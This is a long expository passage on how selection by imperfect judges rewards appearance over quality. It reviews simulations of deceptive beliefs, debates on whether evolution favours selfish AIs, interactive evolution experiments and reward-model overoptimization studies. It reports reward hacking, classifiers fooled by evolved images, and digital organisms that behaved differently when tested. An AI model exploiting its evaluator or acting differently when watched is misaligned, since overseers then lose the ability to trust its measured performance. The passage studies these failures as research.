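Eicher built the simulation up in five levels, 0 to 4. At level 0, children are exact copies of their parents and only one setting varies at a time, with 50 runs for each. With a worthless test, the deceptive share ended at 0.347 and the average true value at −0.028. The deceptive share rises because selection removes beliefs with a negative signal, and half of those that remain are harmful. With a perfect test, the deceptive share fell to zero and true value reached 0.398. Average fitness stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of test quality, so someone who saw only the test scores could not have known whether the test was perfect or worthless.

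The strength of selection, β, hardly affected the outcome. Across all values of β, final true value stayed between 0.174 and 0.227, and the deceptive share between 0.190 and 0.214. Without mutation, the search is limited to the models it started with, and stronger selection mainly makes it settle sooner. At level 1, Eicher varied ρ and β together. When ρ was below 0.6, stronger selection was associated with slightly lower true value, but the effect on the deceptive share was too weak to establish.

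Level 2 replaces the single bell curve with three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs have an average signal of 0.7 and an average true value of 0.7. Deceptive ones have the same average signal but a true value of −0.7, and neutral ones are close to zero on both. The final deceptive ratio was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs and 0.553 when it supplied 50%. True value fell to about zero when the three clusters were equally common, because selection discarded neutral beliefs and favoured the other two kinds equally, so their values cancelled out.

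Eicher calls the increase from 10% to 0.318 troubling, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the size of the deceptive cluster, while the second includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. If the other 90% is split evenly between benign and neutral beliefs, removing all the neutral ones raises the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%. Much of the final ratio therefore probably comes from mildly harmful beliefs in the other clusters. The result shows that a test can leave many harmful beliefs in place, but it doesn't show that selection tripled their number.

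Level 3 adds mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random ones from the whole pool, giving selection new beliefs to act on. At a β of 15, average fitness reached 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. It reached 0.992 when test questions also activated groups of similar beliefs together. True value did not rise with the test score, but fell slightly from −0.058 at a β of 1 to −0.083 at a β of 15. Eicher takes this as a sign that mutation lets evolution exploit deceptive beliefs. The evidence for that is weak, because true value varied by about as much over the same range of β at level 2, which has no mutation.

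### Remedies in the simulation

At level 4, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation. Continually updating the test's questions to target common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, left fitness unchanged and lowered true value by 0.060. Improving the judge, by gradually raising the correlation between signal and true value, lowered the deceptive ratio by 0.044 and fitness by 0.101. It also raised true value by 0.048, though this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

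Only the scenario that combined both changes with mutation raised true value (by 0.122) and lowered the deceptive ratio (by 0.087) while keeping fitness practically the same as in the baseline (a difference of −0.006). Eicher concludes that this scenario improved all three measures, but fitness did not increase.

The comparison with the baseline also makes the combined remedy look better than it should. Mutation alone raised fitness by 0.150, so adopting the other two changes would lower fitness by about 0.156 in a search that already has mutation, as nearly every evolutionary search does. That loss may not matter much, because fitness in this simulation is only the test score, which should fall when a judge stops overrating harmful beliefs.

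The remedy is harder to apply in practice, because the simulation raises the judge's accuracy by changing a number, whereas a real developer would have to find out how to raise it. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, so we can't tell whether updating the test contributed anything to the combined result. The simulated models are also simple, because beliefs act independently and all judges share the same criteria.

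### When real outcomes control reproduction

The judge controls reproduction in both Harris's model and Eicher's. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) instead study a case where a mistaken evaluator guides how candidates change, but real outcomes determine how many descendants they leave.

Their population faces a choice between two actions in every generation. The first succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds otherwise. Individuals that choose the successful action reproduce, and the others leave no offspring. A lineage's behaviour f is the share of its members that choose the first action. Always choosing the likelier action would wipe the lineage out the first time that action failed, and growth over the long run is fastest when f equals p. The cost of any other behaviour, called growth regret, is the expected logarithmic growth that the lineage loses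 per generation:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Now p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. A small part of the population already behaves correctly for the new conditions, with f = 0.6. The rest starts at 0.4 and improves by search. In each generation it creates n variants, each of which closes a random part of the gap to a target. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Theorem 5 covers the case where the target is wrong. It has three parts:

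- **Measured progress is as fast as ever.** The lineage approaches the wrong target at the same rate as it would approach the right one, and more variants make it faster. Each generation multiplies the remaining gap by a factor below 1, and the measured regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.
- **The true regret doesn't vanish.** It converges to the regret of the wrong target, because that is where the lineage ends up.
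- **The population recovers anyway.** The lineage that was correct from the start grows faster than the misdirected one and eventually replaces it.

The recovery is proved by tracking the logarithm of the ratio of the other lineage's size to the misdirected lineage's size. Once the misdirected lineage is near its target, this logarithm rises by an average of R per generation, where R is the target's true regret. By the law of large numbers, the misdirected lineage's share of the population then shrinks roughly as e^(−Rt). The population's average behaviour approaches the optimum at the same rate, and its regret falls at the rate 2R because regret is roughly the square of the distance from the optimum.

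Recovery can be very slow when the target is only slightly wrong. In Lo and Zhao's numerical example for a correct target, the correct lineage starts at one in 10,000. Search with a single variant cuts regret to 1% of its initial value in about 6 generations. With the same settings and a wrong target of 0.55, the misdirected lineage gets close to its target about as quickly, but the correct lineage has an advantage of only 0.005 per generation, so it needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. With a target of 0.5, which is twice as far off, selection corrects the error about four times as fast.

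A slightly wrong target also does less damage. Moving the lineage from 0.4 to a target of 0.55 reduces the true regret from 0.081 to 0.005, despite the evaluator's mistake. A target of 0.3 raises the regret to 0.192, even though the evaluator records steady improvement.

The recovery is possible only if the correct behaviour already exists in the population, because the model has no mutation that could introduce it, and if real outcomes control reproduction. If the evaluator's target also determined the number of offspring, the misdirected lineage would grow faster and drive out the correct one. A search that uses human judgement as its fitness function is in that position, so its mistakes get corrected only if something other than the judge, such as failure in use, also affects which candidates survive.

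### Natural selection or domestication

Who will control the reproduction of AI systems is in dispute. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can act on anything that varies and competes, including AI systems, and that a species usually does better by treating other species selfishly than by helping them. He concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. "Selfish" here describes an effect, not a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret.

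Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles the competition that made wild animals selfish. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. On this view, even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AIs, because buyers and developers select which AIs succeed.

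Biologists have challenged this reassurance. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* warns that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help AIs escape it, much as bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which stopped replicating only in the test environment, are a small-scale example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by human-set benchmarks still counts as domestication. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that AIs evolving outside human control are further off than the biologists suggest. He doesn't dispute the mechanism, and calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in living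 things.

Domestication is a good answer to the fear that AIs will evolve a drive for dominance if breeders can recognise such a drive and refuse to copy the systems that have it, but a weaker one if breeders can't see what they are selecting. In Harris's model, humans have complete control over reproduction, and deception still rises to its maximum if their judgement rewards it. AIs that are harder to interpret can also spread without escaping human control, because people choose them for their greater intelligence and lose interpretability as a result.

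The dispute is mostly about how much control humans have, but the accuracy of their judgement matters separately. In Eicher's simulation, the test alone determines which models reproduce, yet about a third of the surviving beliefs are deceptive when the test is worthless.

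## Experiments in which people breed designs by eye

In interactive evolution, a person acts as the breeder, choosing among candidate designs on a screen. Unlike the judges in the formal models, this person gets tired, sees few candidates and may change their mind, all of which affects how far a search can exploit their judgement.

### How a session runs

A session usually starts with about a dozen random candidates. The user picks the ones they like, the program crosses and mutates them to make the next set, and this continues until the user is satisfied or gives up. Takagi traces the field to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like line drawings by repeatedly selecting some and mutating the genes for the number and angle of their branches.

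The number of candidates a user can compare at a time depends on the medium. SBART, a program for breeding abstract pictures, shows 20 at once. Melodies have to play one after another, so the number is limited by how many the listener can remember. In some programs, the user only chooses parents. Rating every candidate, as other programs require, gives the search more information but tires the user faster.

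Nobody can reliably tell a 62-point picture from a 63-point one, and trying is tiring, so Takagi favours five or seven levels over a scale of 100. Coarse ratings lose information, but in simulations this held the search back only after tens or hundreds of generations, long after a real user would have stopped. Choosing between two candidates at a time is easier still. A knockout tournament among 12 candidates needs only 11 choices, although it reveals little about how the losers rank. People also rate a candidate relative to the others on the screen, so the same design can get different marks in different generations.

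### How fatigue limits exploitation

A person who views 12 candidates in each of 20 generations, the most that Takagi considers normal, sees 240 in total. An automated search can easily test 250,000. If one candidate in 10,000 has a feature that fools the judge, the person has about a 2% chance of seeing one, while the automated search will test about 25.

A small population gives much less protection within a single round. Picking the best of 12 gives a selection intensity of 1.63, close to the 1.755 for keeping the top tenth of a large population, so appearance gains almost as much per round. The main protection is that the session ends early, often while real improvements are still easy to find. Users can also stop early because, as Takagi points out, they can't tell nearly ideal designs apart, so any of these will satisfy them.

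Many remedies for fatigue weaken this protection. One system in Takagi's survey predicts the user's ratings of 200 candidates from their similarity to ones already rated, then shows the user only the ten with the highest predictions. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems*, also used predicted scores to spare the user effort. Another project bred web advertisements by how often customers clicked on them. Passing customers don't tire of judging, so such a search could run indefinitely, even if the advertisements that attract clicks don't sell anything.

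### Paid crowds, and searches where taste is the goal

In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen avoided fatigue by buying judgements on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. In each task, a worker saw the whole population of nine pictures, rated each one's aesthetic appeal from one to five, and was paid $0.05. Five workers rated each generation and a run lasted ten generations, so the judgements for one run cost $2.50. Altogether, 726 people completed 2,300 tasks.

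Workers paid by the task have an incentive to click through quickly. Lehman and Miikkulainen describe no attention checks or screening of workers, so their main defence against careless ratings was the voting scheme. They asked workers to rate every picture separately, partly to encourage deliberation. They also used five workers per generation to sample a range of tastes, which dilutes the noise from any worker who clicks at random. Only each worker's top-rated pictures counted, and pictures became parents in proportion to the number of workers who rated them top. Averaging the ratings had worked less well in preliminary tests, because many interesting pictures divided opinion and lost to mediocre ones that most workers found acceptable.

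To measure progress, Lehman and Miikkulainen mixed favourites from the first and last generations and had ten workers rate them. The best results came from runs that started with pictures a program had selected for rare combinations of visual features. The final pictures from these runs scored significantly higher than the starting ones, and higher than the final pictures from runs with random starts. The method also worked on a deliberately dull task, arranging the same four images on a page.

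The separate ratings make it unlikely that the results only reflected the mood of five workers at the time. They can't reveal a bias that most people share, because the ten workers answered the same question as the selectors. That hardly matters here, because the aim was to make pictures that people like. Anything that makes people like a picture is part of its quality, so by definition none of its appeal is mere appearance, and there is no separate capability to lose.

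Several of the field's successes are of this kind. In one of Takagi's examples, three professional tasters bred a blend of five kinds of coffee bean until they couldn't tell it from a target coffee. The goal was a matching taste, so the blend met it once the tasters couldn't tell the difference. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki's robots are similar, because only people's opinions determine whether a robot moves "adorably".

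Results from such searches can also make human selection look more powerful than it is. Users of the website Picbreeder, who breed from one another's pictures, produced a recognisable skull in 74 generations. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that 20 automated attempts to reproduce this skull failed, although each ran for 30,000 generations. The paper interprets this as a sign that people are unusually good at recognising promising intermediate steps, but acknowledges that this interpretation is controversial. The comparison is uneven because the automated runs had to match one particular image, whereas the users had not set out to make a skull and would have been just as pleased with many other pictures.

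Other searches use a person's judgement to answer a question of fact. Takagi describes one that estimated the depth, mass and size of heavy rock underground. Many combinations of the three fit the gravity readings at the surface, so a geophysicist chose the more plausible ones. But the rock has only one real depth, so a search like this could produce convincing answers that are wrong. Detecting such errors requires a test that doesn't depend on the person who did the selecting.

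### A maze where the score misleads

In *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, Woolley and Stanley (2014) evolved small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. Each robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the general direction of the goal. The maze is "deceptive" in the technical sense that scoring robots by how close they finish to the goal favours those that get stuck in dead ends near the goal over those that have begun the long way round.

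One alternative is novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. Woolley and Stanley combined this with human selection. Users saw 12 robots at a time, each shown as its trail across the maze, and selected the ones that interested them. They could then breed one new generation, run novelty search from the selected robots to get 12 new ones, or optimise the selected robots for closeness to the goal.

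Six users familiar with evolutionary algorithms each solved two mazes five times. In a separate experiment, five people made six attempts at each maze without the novelty option. Each automated method ran 30 times per maze, testing at most 250,000 robots per run. The table gives the average number of robots tested before one came within five units of the goal.

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
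|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Score for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

People with novelty search were clearly the fastest on both mazes. People without it still beat the automated methods on the medium maze, but their results on the hard maze varied so much that their lead over novelty search alone could be due to chance. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.16. People without novelty search needed an average of 1,180 operations to solve the hard maze, compared with 32 for people who had it, and generally could not finish in one sitting.

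Users could see the whole maze, but the robots could not. To find out how much this helped, Woolley and Stanley ran an automated search that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. This search still needed more than three times as many robots as people using novelty search did. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice warning signs that would be hard to write into a score, such as a needless loop in a robot's path. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those signs, but it does show that seeing the route is not enough, because people without novelty search had the same view and were much slower.

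A robot in this experiment could hardly look better than it was, because its trail showed the user everywhere it had been and it counted as a solution only if it reached the goal. The experiment shows that human judgement can improve on a misleading score when the user can see the relevant behaviour, but it doesn't test what happens when candidates' failures can go unseen.

### A flaw the simulator missed

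Engineers have used interactive evolution where a person can see a flaw that the program's measurements leave out. In *Use of Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Simplified Modeling*, Kamalian, Agogino and Takagi (2007) bred designs for a microscopic resonator, a plate that hangs on four thin legs and should vibrate 10,000 times a second. Manufacturing can leave stress in the legs, which shifts this frequency. Their fast simulator can't model the effect, and when engineers built some earlier designs made with it, those most sensitive to stress performed poorly. A more accurate simulator includes the effect but takes much longer.

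Long or narrow legs are the most vulnerable, and an engineer can see these in a drawing. Kamalian and colleagues used the fast simulator to run a search with 80 designs for 80 generations, ranking the designs by frequency, two kinds of stiffness, and area. On six occasions, a person could raise or lower the rank of any design. Rating every generation is tiring, so Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues (2005) had already tested this supervisory role on 13 users.

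The researchers then used the accurate simulator to calculate how far stress would shift the frequency of the top two designs from each run.

| How the search judged designs | Average frequency shift | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | 73% | 14 minutes |
| Fast simulator and a person | 58% | 45 minutes |
| Accurate simulator | 48% | 17.9 hours |

Human judgement closed 60% of the gap between the two simulators in a small fraction of the time. The paper describes the result as within 10% of the accurate simulator's, but the difference is 10 percentage points, which makes the shift about a fifth larger. The search using the accurate simulator also had the advantage of explicitly aiming for the right frequency under stress, though its designs still shifted by almost half.

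This result is better evidence for human judgement than an earlier study of similar devices. In *Optimized Design of MEMS by Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization with Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Takagi and Agogino (2004) found that users more often gave the best rating to designs from searches that included a person. They suggest this is because people can notice flaws that simulators can't model, but designs that merely looked sound to an engineer could have produced the same ratings. The later test rules out that explanation for the smaller frequency shift, because the accurate simulator's results don't depend on how a design looks.

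### Combining taste with measured guidelines

Whereas the person corrected a measurement in the resonator study, Quiroz, Louis and Dascalu tried to use a measurement to restrain the user's taste in *Interactive Evolution of XUL User Interfaces*, which evolved a control panel for a naval combat game. Half of each panel's score came from design guidelines, which call for controls that stand out from the background and have similar colours. The other half depended on the user, who picked the best and worst of ten panels shown from a population of 100. Every panel in the population then earned points for resembling the best and differing from the worst.

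The "user" was a program that always chose the panel with the most blue as the best and the one with the least blue as the worst. The results are therefore about the scoring method and don't show how real people would behave. But because the program had only one preference, and it was known, it is easy to see what else gets selected.

The program also selected for the arrangement of the controls, although the simulated user ignored it. When a panel won for its colour, the program also gave credit to panels with a similar layout, however disorderly. Quiroz and colleagues call this parasitism. Asking the user to choose the best colours and the best layout separately could suppress it, but would be more work for the user. Choosing between whole designs can reward features that the judge never considered, so those features can get worse without anyone being fooled.

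The preference for blue sometimes overrode the guidelines. The search produced blue panels that followed the guidelines when the program showed the ten highest-scoring panels, but blue panels that broke them when it showed the five best and five worst. This is probably because the top ten already met the guidelines fairly well, while the bottom five let the user reward a very blue panel that had failed them. The two halves of the score had equal weight in both cases, so the choice of which panels to display can matter as much as the scoring formula.

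Quiroz and colleagues also tried asking the user for picks less often. When the picks were a few generations apart, the total score hardly changed but the panels became less blue, so a designer who watched only the total would not have noticed that the user was losing influence.

### Human selection as a remedy for bad fitness functions

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, proposes interactive evolution as a partial remedy for badly specified scores such as the one that produced Sims's falling creatures. His example is an office-cleaning robot, which may make new messes if it scores a point for each one it cleans up, or break a vase on the way if it scores only for reaching its destination. Experimenters usually patch the score, as Sims and Krcah did, and Lehman adds that the failed versions often go unreported because they come before the final experiment.

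A person who selects robots directly can reject one that breaks a vase, even if the person hadn't thought of vases beforehand. The maze and resonator experiments support this part of the argument, because in both, people steered the search away from failures that the automatic score had missed.

The remedy works only if the judge can see the failure and recognise it as one. Lehman warns that a robot selected for approval after a quick glance might hide messes under the rug. Farmers who weeded by eye had the same problem, because they spared the weeds that looked like the crop. Lehman calls the quick glance an easy stand-in for the real goal, and contrasts it with carefully testing how dirty the carpet is before and after cleaning. If a careful inspection takes ten minutes, checking all 240 candidates in a long session takes 40 hours.

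To make human selection practical, Lehman suggests training models to predict people's judgements, or spreading the work over many people. With a trained model, a fixed scoring rule again assesses the candidates, instead of people judging them directly. Spreading the work can replace one careful inspection with many quick glances. In Lehman and Miikkulainen's picture experiments, 419 of the 620 workers completed only one task, so most never saw how the population changed from one generation to the next.

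Selection also comes too late to prevent harm during a trial, because the judge rejects the robot only after it has broken the vase. Lehman suggests that people may need to intervene while robots are running, especially if evolution takes place in the real world.

Lehman adopts a framework from an earlier paper by Amodei and colleagues, which gives human feedback as an example of a true but expensive objective. This description fits the cleaning robot well, because an owner who has looked under the rug knows whether the office is clean. It fits less well when an expert can't tell a sound candidate from one that only looks sound, however long they examine it, as may happen with a program that contains a hidden security flaw.

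## Experiments with learned models as judges

A trained model doesn't tire, but it only imitates the people whose choices it learned from. To find out how the differences between its judgements and theirs affect a search, researchers have selected candidates by a model's score and then had the winners judged another way, such as by a human viewer or a larger model.

### Images evolved to satisfy a classifier

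An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled photographs. For any new image, it gives a confidence for each category. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used this confidence as a fitness function in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their main judge was a version of AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

The search used the MAP-Elites algorithm to evolve images for all 1,000 categories at once. It kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each category. At each step it picked one of these images at random, mutated it and scored the result with the classifier. The new image replaced the stored one in every category where it scored higher.

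Nguyen and colleagues tried two kinds of genome. In the direct encoding, the genome was a list of pixel values that started as random noise. In the indirect encoding, it was a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Picbreeder uses the indirect encoding, and AlexNet often recognised the images that Picbreeder's users had bred. The search could therefore have produced pictures that both people and the classifier could recognise.

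Nguyen and colleagues hoped for recognisable images, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns. With the indirect encoding, the median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. The direct encoding did worse, with a median of 22% after 20,000 generations, but it still produced images that the classifier assigned to 45 categories with at least 99% confidence. A smaller network trained on handwritten digits was easier to fool. Within 50 generations, every run had produced unrecognisable images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence.

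The indirectly encoded images shared features with their target categories. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People who knew the category could often see what the classifier had responded to, although they would not have guessed the category themselves. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier learns what separates one category from the others, so the search can produce those details and leave out the rest of the object. Repeating a detail also raised the classifier's confidence, which fell slightly for many images when the researchers removed some of the copies by hand.

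A second classifier would have caught many of these images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for one network, then showed them to another with the same design and training but a different random start. The two networks gave the same top category to 64% of the images, but both were at least 99% confident in only 6%. Including several networks in the fitness function offered less protection. When the score was the average confidence of three networks with different designs, the search reached at least 90% for 231 categories within 4,000 generations. A network outside the search can expose errors peculiar to the judge, but if that network also helps select images, the search can favour those that exploit errors the networks share.

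### Retraining the judge

Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach the classifier to reject the images that had fooled it. They added a category for fooling images, retrained the classifier, and ran the search again. This made no difference for the digit network, and after 15 rounds of retraining the search still found unrecognisable images that scored 99.99%.

For AlexNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the new category, so it had partly learned to detect the encoding's style. A designer using this network to breed pictures with the same encoding would have lost many good candidates.

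### Trained art critics

The problem appeared earlier in evolutionary art. Machado (2017), in *Survival of the Beautiful*, recounts that Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem were the first to apply machine learning in this field, in 1994. They trained neural networks on pictures that a user had evolved by choosing among them, so that the networks could do the choosing instead. By their own account, the results were disappointing, and the search tended to exploit the networks' limitations.

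Later critics did better at narrower tasks. In 2013, Correia and colleagues used classifiers to evolve recognisable faces, flowers and leaves. But Machado reports that searches of this kind quite often settle on images that the network classifies as faces and people do not. Correia and colleagues later evolved images with the opposite error, which people easily see as faces but the network misses. An ordinary search would discard such images without its designer knowing they had existed.

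Machado and colleagues also built a system in which the classifier and the search compete, each adapting to the other. The system keeps changing style, which is useful to an artist who wants novelty. But someone who wants better answers to a factual question needs the judge to become more accurate, and competition doesn't guarantee that. As part of a hypothesis about why models exploit their scores, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a language model and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. The digit network's 15 failed rounds fit this hypothesis better than AlexNet's sharp improvement does.

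### A gold model in place of the truth

The fooling images show where a long search can end up, but not how much selection it takes before quality starts to fall. Measuring that requires reliable judgements of quality at many levels of selection, and paying people for so many judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this cost in 2022 by treating a model's judgements as the true measure of quality.

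The stand-in, or "gold" model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for an earlier project. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same question, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

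They then selected answers by proxy score and scored the selected answers with the gold model. In this setup the gold score is correct by definition, so the proxy is wrong wherever it differs. The proxy represents the judge, and the gold score represents capability.

The simplest selection method is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method, reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

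### Measuring how hard a search selects

To compare different amounts of selection, Gao and colleagues measured how far the selected answers had moved from the language model's ordinary output. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short. If P(x) is the probability of an answer x after selection and Q(x) is its probability before, then

KL = average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over answers drawn from P

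where log is the natural logarithm. KL is zero when selection changes nothing. A rule that discards the worse half of all answers doubles the probability of each remaining one, so its KL is log 2, or about 0.69.

For best-of-n, the KL depends only on n, provided that no two answers tie. Let u be the share of all possible answers that a given answer beats on proxy score. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n answers has to beat the other n − 1, which makes it nu^(n−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and for winners the average of log u is −1/n. Therefore

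KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 10 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.40. Each further tenfold increase in the number of samples adds only about 2.3, so strong selection by this method soon takes a lot of compute.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score in best-of-n followed a simple curve:

gold = d(α − βd)

The score starts at zero, the average for unselected answers. α sets how fast it rises, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. The score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which don't come from the experiment.

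| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from ten answers brings 83% of the greatest possible gain in the gold score. Choosing from 10,000 takes a thousand times as much computation and gives a slightly worse result. The gold score declines slowly and would return to its starting level only at about 24 million answers.

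The proxy score kept rising roughly in line with d, so it does not show where the gold score peaks. If it were exactly proportional to d, it would rise by 43% between n = 147 and n = 10,000, while the gold score fell by 19%.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then extended the experiment to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

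Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Because the study tested only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much more capable models.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the peak, because quality would then keep rising, as in the earlier example with uncorrelated appearance. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Heavy-tailed errors could also cause such a decline.

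The smooth curve averages over many questions, and the results for single questions are much more erratic. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the correct answer, "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34.

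### What changes when selection repeats

Best-of-n always draws from the same source, and no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was there. If one story in a thousand features a wedding, best-of-10 can raise the share to one in a hundred at most. In an evolutionary search, the winners' descendants form the next round. If they inherit the wedding, three rounds of tenfold increases could be enough for weddings to appear in almost every story.

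Reinforcement learning also builds on its earlier gains, and it has produced the same result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI research, retells how Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a language model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. The trained model steered stories towards a wedding party, however they began. Christiano suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment would be more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

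Repeated selection needs far fewer candidates than a single round to reach the same KL from the original source. Suppose a search makes ten varied copies of a parent, keeps the best, and does this five times, for a total of 50 candidates. If KL added up over the rounds, the total would match choosing the best of about 3,000 candidates in one round. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that d, the square root of KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If d also added up over rounds of evolution, the same 50 candidates would match choosing the best of about 4.6 quadrillion. Neither rule comes from measurements of an evolutionary search. Mutation can also produce candidates that the original source never would, in which case KL becomes infinite and is no longer a useful measure.

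One search method can use more KL than another without doing more damage. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and took more KL to rise and to fall than in best-of-n. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare search methods. The best-of-n table therefore doesn't show how many generations of an evolutionary search are safe.

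In this experiment, the common penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, only had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score reached at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also estimated the possible effect of fresh labels. If a developer divides the training into k stages and trains a new proxy before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four stages would add 0.69 points. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that d adds up across stages. It also can't hold for arbitrarily large k, because each stage would then cover a very short distance, where the formula breaks down.

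### Later tests with larger models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, declined with too much training. The curve that describes this decline in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, a known source of bias, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

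Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted a simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not found. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192.

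Their theory sets two limits on the gain. Let K be the KL that selection may use, M the number of comparisons, and σ the standard deviation of true quality, which follows a bell curve. Then

gain ≤ σ√(2K) and gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2M))

The first limit holds because results can't improve much if they must stay close to the original output. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the theory, the judge has no information about any other answer, so at best it can find the best of those 2M.

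If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the measured peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A formula using log M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better when random error had changed a third of the labels. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, the square root fit better. The results are therefore strong evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

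The second limit also suggests that K should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because selecting harder can't extract information that the judge doesn't have. However, the theory leaves out the important fact that real reward models generalise from features such as tone and length. All of the questions in this test were new to the proxies, so they had to generalise. Generalising makes a judge useful for unseen candidates, but it also creates the errors that a search can exploit.

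### The gold model's own mistakes

A gold model is itself trained on people's choices, so the experiments measure the gap between proxy and gold scores but don't measure any gap between the gold score and what people really want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked, and a gold model trained on their choices will then reward the same appearance.

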